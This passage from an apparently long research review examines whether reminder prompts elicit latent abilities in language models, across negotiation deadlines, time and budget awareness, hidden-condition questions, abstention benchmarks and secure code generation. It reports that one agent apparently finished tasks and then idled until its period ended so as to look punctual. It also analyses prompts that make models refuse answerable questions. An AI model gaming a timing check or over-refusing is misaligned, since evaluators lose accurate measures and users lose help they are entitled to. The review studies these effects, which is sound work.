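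The drops of 3 to 11 points on a single problem are a fairer estimate of the lost accuracy. The rule, the reminder or both could have caused these drops, since the paper reports accuracy under a rule only for the reminder format. Someone who adds a reminder to improve compliance should also measure the accuracy of the answers.

### Negotiating against a clock

Unlike a formatting rule, which stays the same for the whole reply, a deadline gets closer. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), two copies of a model negotiated a job offer, one as the hiring manager and the other as the candidate. They had to settle seven issues, including salary, holiday and start date, and each had a private table showing how many points every option was worth to it. Some issues put the two sides in direct conflict, while others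 allowed trades that left both better off. At each turn, an agent (a model acting in one of these roles) could accept the latest offer, make a new one, or walk away to an alternative worth 4,500 points.

The agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds. To imitate speech, the program deducted time for each message at a rate of 150 words per minute, and the instructions explained this. In the control condition, the agents learned the total time at the start and got no updates. In the countdown condition, every message also began with the time remaining, such as "137 seconds left".

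With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model that powered ChatGPT at the time, the countdown raised the number of deals from 12 in 300 negotiations (4%) to 97 in 300 (32%). The rate rose from 11% to 56% at the longest limit and from 0% to 8% at the shortest. The offers hardly changed. Their combined value to the two sides was almost the same in both conditions, and so was the number of words per negotiation. But after allowing for the deadline and the value of each offer, Sehgal and colleagues found that the odds of acceptance were more than six times as high with the countdown.

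The same model closed 98 to 100% of deals when the limit was five to nine turns instead of a time in seconds. Agents in the timed control condition exchanged 6.7 messages on average, so they usually had enough turns to agree but didn't. This is good evidence that the ability to reach a deal was latent under the plain deadline, but weaker evidence about the ability to manage time, because a turn limit removes the need to estimate how long messages take. Sehgal and colleagues make the same point and don't treat the two conditions as an exact match.

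### Reminders, hints and instructions about time

The countdown is an informative hint rather than a reminder, because it gave the agents an exact figure they didn't already have. They had no clock, though they could have estimated the time left from the speaking rate and the length of the conversation. Word counts became a much poorer guide to the time when the experimenters stopped counting speaking time against the limit and shortened the limits. The countdown still raised the deal rate from 1% to 84% at a limit of 30 seconds.

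Sehgal and colleagues also tried three other additions, which differ in what they gave the agents.

| Addition | Kind | What the agents gained |
|---|---|---|
| The total time limit, repeated at every turn | Reminder prompt | Nothing they didn't already have |
| The seconds left, at every turn | Informative hint | The current time remaining |
| "Deadline approaching-act with urgency," at every turn | Instruction | A way to behave, and a vague claim about the time |
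| A request to estimate elapsed and remaining time before acting | Instruction | A procedure to follow, but no clock |

Repeating the total limit is the only pure reminder in the table. The researchers tested it on three models, with 300 negotiations per model in each condition. The figures are the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Condition | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | GPT-5-mini |
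|---|---|---|---|
| Limit stated once | 40.0% | 2.3% | 19.0% |
| Limit repeated | 47.3% | 6.7% | 16.3% |
| Countdown | 68.0% | 23.0% | 28.0% |

The reminder produced about a quarter of the countdown's gain for GPT-4.1 and a fifth for GPT-5.1-chat-latest. GPT-5-mini did slightly worse with the reminder. GPT-4.1's gain of 7.3 points is about as large as chance could plausibly produce with this many negotiations. So some models may have given the deadline less weight as the conversation went on, but that explains only a small part of their trouble. The researchers ran these tests several months after the original ones, and the name GPT-5.1-chat-latest doesn't refer to a fixed version, so the figures can be compared within a column but not with the earlier 4% and 32%.

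The urgency message worked better than the countdown, even though it contained no figures. Its advantage was clear at 360 seconds and across the three limits together. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that knowing the time isn't always the main obstacle, and that models can fail to turn time pressure into a suitable strategy. This is plausible, but the message also told the agents how to act from the start, when the deadline was still minutes away. It may have made them more willing to settle regardless of the time left, which would be a default shift. Paired scoring could check this by showing the same message to agents with plenty of time left. If they settled just as quickly, the experimenters would have learned little from the message about the models' sense of time.

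Asking the agents to track the time themselves affected the three models very differently. This test had its own control and countdown runs.

| Condition | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit stated once | 43.3% | 1.7% | 16.3% |
| Told to track time | 55.7% | 35.7% | 14.3% |
| Countdown | 70.3% | 23.7% | 35.3% |

GPT-5.1-chat-latest did better when it estimated the time than when the program supplied it. Since the instruction to estimate added no information about the clock, this is the study's best evidence that the model could already handle a deadline using what was in its prompt. But the closing rate doesn't show whether its estimates were accurate. Having to think about the deadline before every move may have worked much as the urgency message did.

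The instruction to track time could greatly hurt GPT-5-mini's performance. Without the charge for speech, the model closed 95 to 98% of deals in the control condition, but only 21%, 52% and 60% with the instruction at the three time limits, from shortest to longest. Making the estimates may have used up time, which would fit the better results at longer limits. An evaluator who had tried this instruction on only one model would have reached the wrong conclusion about at least one of the others.

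### Models that showed little or no effect

Sehgal and colleagues compared the control and countdown conditions on ten configurations, counting each reasoning setting of a model separately. The countdown produced a statistically significant gain in five. GPT-4.1 was the most successful negotiator, and its deal rate rose from 44.7% to 72.0% with the countdown. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off closed no deals in either condition, and its highest deal rate at any reasoning setting was 3.7%.

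Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never closed a deal, so its results can't show whether it used the time well. The researchers suspect it was a weak negotiator in this setting. Its long messages are another likely reason for the few deals. With reasoning off, it wrote about 200 words per message, so at 150 words per minute it got through only about three messages before the time ran out. A reminder to be brief might have helped it more than any information about the deadline.

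Reasoning caused a similar problem elsewhere. In the control condition, Qwen3-8B closed 31.3% of deals with reasoning off and none with it on. When reasoning, it produced about 2,500 tokens before each message and typically sent only two messages. GPT-5 was nearly as slow, and the countdown could do little for agents that had no time left to exchange offers.

Yet the countdown moved Qwen3-8B with reasoning off only from 31.3% to 31.7%, despite plenty of room to improve, and the researchers don't know why. In a harder negotiation, in which a start-up hires an animator, the countdown raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest from zero by only 3 to 5 points at the longer limits. When the task was easy, because speech didn't use up time and the limit was two minutes or more, nearly every negotiation succeeded with or without the countdown. The countdown's effect is therefore visible only when the task is hard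 enough for the deadline to matter but still within the model's ability.

### When agents can see the time or their budget

Other work confirms that showing a model the time doesn't ensure that the model will use it. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, studied when an assistant should look something up again. For example, it can repeat a share price it fetched a few seconds ago, but after an hour it should check again. They took 1,864 conversations, made three versions of each with different time gaps before the last question, and asked people whether the assistant should check again. They then scored 18 models on how well their choices matched people's, using a measure on which always checking and never checking both score 50%.

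The best model scored just above 55% without timestamps, and no model scored above 65% with a timestamp on every message. Most models checked more often with timestamps, both when people wanted a check and when people thought it unnecessary, so much of the change was a shift in their default toward checking. A score that counted only missed checks would have shown a large improvement.

Cheng and colleagues also tried a true reminder: "Note that the environment may be dynamic. Be aware of the time elapsed." It had little or no effect. A longer prompt with rules and worked examples helped the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini substantially but did little for most others. Fine-tuning produced large gains in the small open models they trained. In the written reasoning of the Qwen3 models, fewer than 4% of the passages contained a timestamp, though every message had one. This suggests that the models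 often left the timestamps unused, so the reminder didn't fix the kind of failure a reminder ought to fix.

More recent agents are better at keeping to time, but they vary widely. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work on each of 222 tasks for a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours. All the agents could check a clock. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 39%. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 did so in only 4%, usually running over on short requests and stopping early on long ones.

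One of Fable's runs shows why a reminder of the time limit might not have helped. Asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, Fable reasoned for ten minutes before first checking the clock. It then wrote that it was checking the time to pace itself against the 1.25-minute window, and answered at 15 minutes. Fable still had access to the request, but it started counting only when it first checked the clock.

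An agent can finish on time without using the time it was given, so an evaluator who measured only punctuality would credit it for waiting. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed 49 of Astra's on-time runs on tasks other than exam questions and found 14 in which the agent appeared to finish and then slept until the period was over. On nearly two thirds of tasks, agents scored the same with the longest period as with the shortest, though the longest was typically 16 times as long.

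The agents did use time cues well when asked how long a finished task had taken. When Sol could see the session's timestamps and logs, its estimates were typically off by a factor of only 1.07. After the researchers removed those cues, the factor rose to 5.38 for Sol and about 2.6 for Fable and Astra. Most of the error for Sol and Astra came from short exam questions that they had answered without other tools. The agents' estimates apparently depended much more on the session record than on any internal sense of time.

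Emphasis alone doesn't seem to make models keep to a limit either. In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) told models to treat time as their "most critical resource", gave them a four-part plan for managing it, and supplied a timer. When the limit was three quarters of a model's usual time, GPT-5.1 used the timer on only 8 to 40% of problems, depending on the benchmark, and finished 33 to 48% of problems on time. DeepSeek-V3.2 used the timer on every problem but finished only a third of the hardest maths problems on time. Training Qwen3-8B on examples, and then with rewards for answering on time, raised its on-time rate on those problems from 30.0% to 53.3%.

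Budgets of tokens, money or tool calls pose a similar difficulty, and designs for handling them readily mix several kinds of help. For example, the tracker in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) displays how many tool calls an agent has used and how many it has left, which is an informative hint. It also opens with advice on how to use them and repeats an instruction to make the best use of what remains.

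Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested the underlying judgement more directly by stopping recorded runs at each turn, telling the agent how much it had used so far, and asking it to estimate what it still needed or declare the task impossible. In every environment, the five models underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it. In runs that went on to fail, the agents still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Still, stopping a run at the first "impossible" would have saved 28 to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model.

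Lin and colleagues then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to make these judgements in a box-pushing puzzle. Its accuracy at telling feasible tasks from impossible ones rose from 25.5% to about 90%, and they infer that the ability was latent and the model had lacked only the right format. The low starting score suggests a problem with format or a strong bias towards one answer. But a shift in the model's default answer could also raise accuracy on a two-way question, and fine-tuning can teach a new skill as well as bring out an existing one. The model was much worse at estimating the amount still needed. Even after further training with rewards, its predicted range contained the true figure only 47% of the time.

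## Can a reminder make a model notice a hidden condition?

A reminder about a formatting rule or a deadline only has to repeat something already in the prompt. But many everyday questions depend on a condition that nobody mentions, such as that a shop has to be open or that one person can't carry a sofa. A model that overlooks such a condition may still have the knowledge to spot it. Researchers have reported large gains in several experiments from prompts that tell a model to look more carefully. But most of these experiments used only questions where a hidden condition applied, so a model could have improved just by assuming one more often, whatever the question. Researchers who also tested everyday questions without such a condition found that most of their prompts made models no better at telling the two kinds apart.

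### Trick questions and GPT-3

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, ran an early version of the experiment with 50 questions, each containing a mistake. One asks where on their bodies whales have gills, and another asks who designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid. Whales have no gills and the church is in Barcelona, so a good answer points out the mistake. A late GPT-3 model did so for 18% of the questions and went along with the mistake in 72%. When the researchers added "Think carefully and check the question for invalid assumptions," the model pointed out the mistake in 54% and went along with it in 28%.

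When the model went along with a mistake, the researchers reset it and asked for the relevant fact, such as where the church is. They counted the model as fooled only if it then answered correctly. So in the 72% of cases where the mistake fooled it, the model had the fact it needed but didn't use it. The reminder apparently got it to use such facts much more often, which is good evidence of latent knowledge.

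This result is weaker evidence that the model could tell a flawed question from a sound one. All 50 questions contained a mistake, and the reminder suggested that they did. Hagendorff and colleagues didn't try the reminder on sound questions, so the model might have found fault with those too. Wrong answers other than the expected slip rose from 10% to 18%.

ChatGPT-4 caught 88% of the mistakes without any reminder, while human participants caught 26%. As with "Let's think step by step", a newer model needed no prompt for most of what the older one did only when prompted. But much newer models still failed on a simpler kind of question.

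### The car wash question

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away and asked whether he should walk or drive. All four recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a follow-up by the company Opper AI, in which 42 of 53 models recommended walking on a single try and only five answered correctly ten times out of ten.

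Models also miss hidden conditions in problems that don't involve cars. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 100 brainteasers in 20 categories. One category includes a question in which a boat needs repair at a dock 100 metres along the shore, and its owner asks whether to walk or sail there. The models averaged 40% on the five questions in this category, and GPT-4o got none right. For the two models that Tang tested with and without extended thinking, it raised overall scores by only about 3 points and lowered scores in some categories.

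Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, looked for a prompt that would fix the mistake. Jo set the distance at 100 metres and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of six conditions. Five conditions used a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's question.

| System prompt | Correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
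| Role of an expert adviser | 0 |
| Role, plus facts about the user and the car | 6 |
| Role, plus a four-step framework | 17 |
| Role, framework and facts | 19 |
| All of these, plus further background | 20 |

The framework comes from job interview training and consists of describing the situation, task, action and result in order. It is more than a reminder because it gives a procedure, but it contains nothing about cars. Jo attributes its success to the task step. The model described the task as something to do with the car, such as getting it to the car wash, in all 17 correct replies, and in terms of the person in the three wrong ones.

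The facts helped much less, even though one of them was that the car was parked in the driveway. This suggests that the model's main problem wasn't a lack of information. Jo also followed up each wrong answer by asking, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" With no system prompt, the model then corrected itself 19 times out of 20. The model clearly had the information that the car needed to be at the car wash. But the follow-up is a leading question, as Jo acknowledges, and it points out most of what the model had missed.

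"Drive" was the right answer in every trial, so the framework may only have made the model more likely to answer "drive", without helping it notice that the car had to be at the car wash. Paired scoring would have needed a second question in which the car can stay at home, such as whether to walk or drive to the same car wash to buy a gift card.

### The same prompt inside a longer one

Jo ran a second experiment after the interview-coaching product that inspired the first began to answer "walk". *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reports that the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 100 times out of 100 when given the framework in its original ten-line prompt. When the same framework was inside the product's prompt of more than 60 lines, the model answered correctly 0 times out of 20 with one user profile and 6 out of 20 with another. Jo didn't test Sonnet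 4.6 without a system prompt, so it's unclear how much of the perfect score came from the framework.

Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to state its conclusion before reasoning. In one reply, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", then went through the four steps, noted that the car had to be there, and finally recommended driving. This fits the earlier evidence that written reasoning helps most when it comes before the answer.

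However, that reply came from a separate manual test. In the 40 recorded trials with the long prompt, only seven replies mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, so the model usually didn't find the condition even after committing to an answer. The long prompt also included instructions to play a job candidate and to keep most answers to between 30 and 60 words, which leaves little room for four steps of reasoning. Removing one instruction at a time would show which of them hurt performance. Until someone does that, people who rely on such a prompt should test it inside the full prompt they will use.

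### A 15-point gain from small hints

Li and colleagues studied the problem on a larger scale, and the two versions of their paper reach different conclusions. For the March version, they wrote a benchmark of 500 questions. In most of them, an obvious cue favours one option, but an unstated condition rules it out. For example, someone wants the quickest way to get a 500-pound gun safe upstairs and asks whether to carry it alone or hire movers. Fourteen models answered each question ten times and got credit only if all ten answers were right. No model scored above 75%.

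They also measured how likely six open-weight models were to answer the car wash question immediately with "walk" or "drive". All six preferred "walk". Changing the distance affected this preference between 8.7 and 38 times as much as changing the purpose of the trip. As the distance grew from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, the models switched to "drive" between 800 metres and 3 kilometres, and their preferences followed much the same curve for a trip to a coffee shop. The models apparently treated the question as one about distance. They had no chance to reason in writing, so this test resembles the forced baseline and may exaggerate the problem in ordinary use.

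Some of the 500 questions came with a small hint, such as emphasis on the words "my car". Models averaged 59.2% accuracy on questions without a hint and 74.5% on questions with one. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the models had the relevant knowledge but failed to infer the condition. Their project's results page, *Leaderboard, probes, and mitigation*, states more bluntly that "the knowledge is present."

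The gain is probably smaller than it looks. The hint scores of all 14 models fit a set of just 37 questions, which suggests that the comparison was between different sets of questions. The models averaged 69.2% on the original scenarios where the condition applied, and the hints add about 5 points to that. Some hints also added information. For example, the gun safe hint includes the words "by myself", which rules out a helper.

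A gain of 5 points would still be interesting if the hints helped models notice the condition, but the hinted questions all had a condition to notice. The March version shows why this matters. For that version, Li and colleagues also wrote a twin of each original scenario with the condition removed. In one twin, a desk lamp replaces the gun safe, and in another, the user wants a car wash gift card. Average accuracy on the twins was 50.9%, and 12 of the 14 models did worse on them than on the originals. The models often recommended the more demanding option when it was no longer needed.

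### Measuring whether a model can tell the difference

In the revision, Li and colleagues put such pairs at the centre of the analysis. They call their measure selectivity:

S = p(A) − p(R).

Here p(A) is the probability that the model picks the answer the condition requires when the condition is active, such as "drive" when the car needs washing. p(R) is the probability that it picks the same answer when the condition is absent, such as when the user only wants a gift card. A model that always answers "drive" has a selectivity of 1 − 1 = 0, and one that always answers "walk" has a selectivity of 0 − 0 = 0. A model that answers perfectly has a selectivity of 1 − 0 = 1.

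Suppose a prompt raises the probability that a model answers "drive" from 0.60 to 0.80 on questions where driving is right, and from 0.10 to 0.30 on questions where it is wrong. Selectivity, the difference between the two probabilities, is 0.50 both before the prompt (0.60 − 0.10) and after it (0.80 − 0.30). The prompt has only made the model more likely to answer "drive" on both kinds of question, but an evaluator who tested only questions where driving is right would report a gain of 20 percentage points. If the probability had stayed at 0.10 on questions where driving is wrong, selectivity would have risen to 0.70.

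Selectivity is also directly related to accuracy. If the two versions are equally common, average accuracy is

[p(A) + 1 − p(R)] / 2 = (1 + S) / 2.

In the example, accuracy is 75% both before and after the prompt, because the model loses as many correct answers on one version as it gains on the other. Reporting p(A) and p(R) as well is useful because models with the same selectivity can make opposite kinds of mistakes.

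### CORE-100

The revision adds a second benchmark, CORE-100, with 100 everyday scenarios in four versions each. The car wash question is an illustration here.

| Version | What it contains | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Active | A condition that applies but goes unstated | The user wants to wash a car |
| Explicit | The same scenario with the condition spelled out | A clause adds that the car must be there |
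| Salience control | The same scenario with a clause of equal length that doesn't state the condition | A clause adds some other detail |
| Removed | A similar scenario without the condition | The user wants a gift card |

The salience control tests whether any extra clause would help by making the model pay more attention. In July 2026, ten models answered each of the 400 prompts seven times. The models had to choose between two options, so a simple program could score nearly every answer.

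Li and colleagues tested candidate scenarios on a pool of 22 trained raters and dropped those where the condition was debatable. On the final 100 scenarios, the raters chose the required answer 96.5% of the time when the condition was active and 9.8% of the time when it was absent, for a selectivity of 0.867. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these figures somewhat overstate human performance, because they used the same ratings to choose which scenarios to keep.

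| | p(A) | p(R) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed an active condition, so it would have scored perfectly on a test with only active scenarios. But in 19 of the 100 scenarios, it usually gave the same answer after the condition was removed. GPT-5.4 did this in 29 scenarios and usually missed the active condition in only eight. All ten models applied absent conditions more often than they missed active ones. Raters found the versions with the condition removed less natural, which may partly explain this result, since models may answer slightly odd questions more cautiously.

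Spelling out the condition helped the models that had room to improve. It raised accuracy on the active scenarios by 16.3 points for Llama 4 Scout, 11.0 for GPT-OSS-120B, 8.4 for Qwen3-32B and 5.4 for GPT-5.4. The salience control never raised accuracy by more than 0.1 points, so the improvement came from the content of the clause. This partly supports the March conclusion, since these models could often use the condition once they were told it. But the clause stated the inference they had failed to make. Li and colleagues also stated the condition only where it applied, so this test can't measure selectivity.

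### Which prompts improved selectivity?

Li and colleagues then tried four general instructions on Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek R1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-120B. They asked the model to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, to break the goal down into the steps or resources it required, or to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable and check whether its answer would still work.

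The researchers preregistered twelve comparisons, testing each of the first three instructions on four models. Only one comparison showed a clear improvement after they corrected for the number of tests. The instruction to break down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.041. The model gave the required answer 3.3 percentage points more often when the condition was active and 0.9 points less often when it was absent, as a real improvement should. The same instruction lowered GPT-OSS-120B's selectivity by 0.056, but that result wasn't statistically significant after the correction.

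The instruction's effect on GPT-5.4 depended on the test. In the March version, Li and colleagues reported that listing the necessary conditions raised the model's accuracy on the first benchmark by 6.3 points, and they presented the instruction as a promising remedy. In the revision they reported a gain of 9 points, which appeared on questions with and without the condition. On CORE-100, the instruction raised the share of required answers by only 0.4 points when the condition was active and by 4.9 points when it was absent. Selectivity changed by −0.044, so the model had become slightly more cautious but no better at recognising when caution was necessary.

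Differences in grading may explain some of the disagreement. A language model graded the free-form answers on the first benchmark. When two people re-graded 300 answers, they agreed with the model about 90% of the time overall, but one of them agreed on only 74.7% of the answers to questions without the condition. The two benchmarks also contain different scenarios, so grading is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement.

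Almost all of GPT-5.4's remaining mistakes on the active scenarios were of the car wash type, in which some object has to be present. It answered 47% of those correctly and practically all the others, which left about 8 points to gain. None of the four instructions raised its score by more than 0.4 points, but stating the condition raised it by 5.4. GPT-5.4 could therefore often use a condition that it failed to find when told to look.

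The fourth instruction had the largest effect. DeepSeek R1's performance on active scenarios barely changed, but it gave the unnecessary answer 30.8 percentage points more often when the condition was absent, and its selectivity fell by 0.311. Having to imagine an obstacle apparently led the model to behave as if there were one. Without scenarios in which the condition was removed, the test would have suggested that the instruction had almost no effect.

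These results make it hard to accept a gain on active scenarios as evidence that a prompt has brought out an ability to notice hidden conditions, but they don't rule out such an ability. Li and colleagues tried only one wording of each instruction, and Claude Opus 4.6 had no room to improve on the active scenarios. None of the instructions pointed to a particular feature of the scenario, as "Note that the lengths are in different units" does, so the results apply more directly to general instructions than to reminders.

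### Questions that have no answer

Sometimes the hidden problem is that the question can't be answered as it stands. For example, a dog's owner says the vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A model should abstain, or withhold a definite answer, perhaps by asking for the weight. A prompt that encourages abstention has the same problem as the car wash prompts, because it may also lead the model to refuse questions it could have answered.

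*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. It measured recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, and precision, the share of its abstentions that were appropriate. Adding a system prompt that described when a model shouldn't give a definite answer increased recall for both reasoning and ordinary models, without a significant loss of precision.

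If a reminder raises recall by some factor without changing precision, selectivity rises by the same factor. Suppose a model faces 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions. Without the reminder, it abstains on 40 of the unanswerable questions and 4 of the answerable ones, so its precision is 40/44, or 91%. With the reminder, it abstains on 70 and 7, so its precision is still 91%. Here p(A) is the chance of abstaining on an unanswerable question and p(R) is the chance of abstaining on an answerable one, so selectivity, p(A) − p(R), rises from 0.36 to 0.63.

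On this measure, the abstention prompt did better than most of the instructions on CORE-100. It can still make a model refuse more answerable questions, as in the example, where these refusals rose from 4 to 7. Precision also depends on how common unanswerable questions are. If the model in the example faced ten answerable questions for each unanswerable one, it would wrongly refuse one question for each one it rightly refused, and its precision would be 50%. The prompt might therefore be much more annoying in ordinary use than one would expect from the benchmark.

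Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that the prompt fixes the underlying weakness. They found that two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models often gave a definite answer even when their written reasoning included doubts. A model can evidently detect that something is missing and fail to act on it, and a reminder to look more carefully wouldn't address that failure.

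Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this gap in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, using maths problems that lacked necessary information or were flawed in other ways. Their standard prompt already told the models to add no assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. Even so, the five reasoning models abstained on only 17 to 54% of the flawed problems in the harder of two datasets.

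The researchers interrupted the models during failed attempts and asked them to explain why the problem had no answer. The models often explained correctly, but this shows only that they could identify the flaw once the request had told them there was one. A test on the models' internal signals is more convincing because it also included solvable problems. A simple classifier trained on those signals could distinguish the two kinds of problem, in most cases with more than 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning. The signals therefore contained the information, though that doesn't prove the models could use it.

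Liu and colleagues then used the classifier to monitor the models as they reasoned. When it detected a flawed problem, they intervened to encourage the model to abstain. In each cell, the first figure is for the standard prompt alone and the second is for the standard prompt with the intervention.

| Model | Abstention on flawed problems | Accuracy on sound problems |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9%, 60.9% | 62.0%, 60.9% |
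| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1%, 73.9% | 69.7%, 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0%, 74.3% | 70.4%, 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2%, 75.3% | 60.9%, 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2%, 78.2% | 66.6%, 65.0% |

Abstention rose by 24 to 53 points, while accuracy on sound problems fell by at most 2.5 points. A general increase in caution would have lowered accuracy far more. Because the models' weights didn't change, this is fairly strong evidence of a latent ability that the written instruction had only partly brought out. But part of the improvement came from the classifier, which had learned to recognize flawed problems from 2,000 pairs of sound and flawed ones.

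Training the model itself can reduce accuracy more. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B in three ways and tested it on 274 problems with a missing premise. They gave the most credit for asking for the missing fact, less for an answer conditional on that fact, such as a formula, and even less for simply abstaining.

| Training rewards | Score on missing-premise problems | Accuracy on GSM8K |
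|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 8.7 | 93.9% |
| Correct answers, and "I don't know" when a premise is missing | 48.7 | 88.0% |
| Correct answers, and preferably asking or a conditional answer when a premise is missing | 51.7 | 91.5% |

Before this training, the model scored 22.8 on the missing-premise problems. Rewarding only correct answers therefore made it worse at handling missing premises, probably because pointing one out earned no reward. Rewarding "I don't know" reversed this but left the model 5.8 points behind on ordinary maths problems. Rewarding more helpful responses reduced that deficit to 2.4 points. The accuracy figures don't show how many of the lost problems the model refused and how many it got wrong.

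Tong and colleagues also compared their method with one that relies on prompting and concluded that prompting alone doesn't make a model handle missing premises reliably. Their method trained the model on 120,000 problems with missing premises, which may have taught it a new skill, as other fine-tuning can.

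## Do security reminders make generated code safer?

People who ask a model for a program rarely mention security, but they usually expect the program to withstand an attack. Security is therefore an unstated requirement, like having the car with you at the car wash. Researchers can test for it by attacking the finished program. They can also check whether the program still works, which reveals some of the drawbacks of extra caution. On a benchmark of small web applications, a generic security reminder helped one strong reasoning model almost as much as a prompt that named the flaws to avoid. Several weaker models gained little. In large existing codebases, most of the working code that models wrote was still insecure, even when the prompt named the flaw.

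### How BaxBench works

In *BAXBENCH*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) asked models to write backends, the server programs behind websites and apps. The benchmark has 392 tasks, which pair each of 28 scenarios, such as a forum or a shopping cart, with each of 14 frameworks (ready-made code for building backends). Each prompt specifies exactly which requests the program must answer. The evaluators run the finished program in isolation and send it ordinary requests to test whether it works. They then attack it with exploits that security experts wrote for that scenario.

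A program counts as correct if it passes all the functional tests, and as correct and secure if every exploit against it also fails. A successful exploit proves that a program is insecure, but a program that passes may still have flaws that nobody tested for, so the security scores are upper limits.

One scenario asks for a calculator that takes a sum as text and returns the result. The easiest solution in many languages is a command that runs any text as code, which works out "3 + 4 - 2" correctly but also runs whatever an attacker types. A secure calculator has to check the text first, and the models' secure calculators were about 15% longer than their exploitable ones.

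Vero and colleagues compared three prompts. The first did not mention security. The second added a generic reminder to follow security best practices, which is close to a pure reminder prompt because it names no flaw and gives no method. The third, which they call the oracle reminder, listed the flaws expected in the scenario and how to avoid them, so it is an informative hint with instructions. They describe it as unrealistic because a user would have to know the flaws in advance.

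### Reasoning models and others

Without a reminder, none of the 11 models in the original study produced correct and secure programs on more than 37% of tasks. The exploits broke about half of the programs that worked. Vero and colleagues focus on five of the top-performing models to examine the effect of the other two prompts. The generic reminder considerably improved the results of the three reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, but made no significant difference to those of GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Vero and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps a model anticipate flaws. This is plausible, but a comparison of five models that also differ in other ways can't establish it.

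Claude 3.5 Sonnet's detailed results show that a large change can be reported as "no significant difference". Vero and colleagues ran the model on 351 tasks, both alone and inside OpenHands, a coding-agent scaffold. In each cell, the first figure is for correct programs and the second is for those that were also secure.

| Prompt | Model alone | Model in the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 53.6%, 32.9% | 59.5%, 31.8% |
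| Generic reminder | 45.5%, 34.5% | 47.7%, 35.1% |
| Oracle reminder | 41.0%, 35.4% | 45.9%, 39.0% |

For the model alone, the secure share of working programs rose from 61% to 76% with the generic reminder. That share would also rise if the reminder only broke some of the insecure programs. Working but exploitable programs fell by 9.7 points, while correct and secure ones rose by only 1.6, so most of the change could have come from broken programs. The increase is therefore weak evidence that the reminder brought out security knowledge.

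### What a reminder did for Claude Opus 4.5

Results for a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, are much more convincing. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) reports them, but the figures come from BaxBench's official leaderboard as of 4 October 2026, not from Farinha's own experiments.

| Prompt | Correct | Correct and secure | Correct but exploitable | Secure share of correct programs |
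|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 86.2% | 56.1% | 30.1% | 65% |
| Generic reminder | 84.7% | 66.1% | 18.6% | 78% |
| Oracle reminder | 80.9% | 68.6% | 12.2% | 85% |

On 392 tasks, these percentages correspond to 220, 259 and 269 correct and secure programs. The generic reminder added 39 and the oracle reminder added 49, so the generic one produced about four fifths of the oracle's gain. That fraction is approximate, because a difference of 10 programs could easily be chance. The gain of 39 is less likely to be chance, although the 392 tasks reuse the same 28 scenarios and so aren't fully independent.

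Broken programs can't explain this gain, because the number of programs that were both correct and secure rose substantially, while the number of correct programs fell only from 338 to 332. The generic reminder named no flaws, so Opus 4.5 must have used what it had already learned to work out which flaws were likely and how to prevent them. This is good evidence of a latent capability.

Vero and colleagues had seen something similar in individual scenarios. In the forum scenario and one about a logging service, some models wrote mostly insecure programs without reminders and mostly secure ones with them. They infer that these models could write secure code but weren't focusing on security.

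Farinha distinguishes a capability failure, in which a model can't build a protection, from a specification failure, in which it leaves the protection out because nobody asked for it. Many of Opus 4.5's insecure programs seem to be specification failures. But BaxBench has no matching tasks in which a protection is unnecessary, so the reminder may just have made the model more cautious on every task.

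### Why fewer programs work

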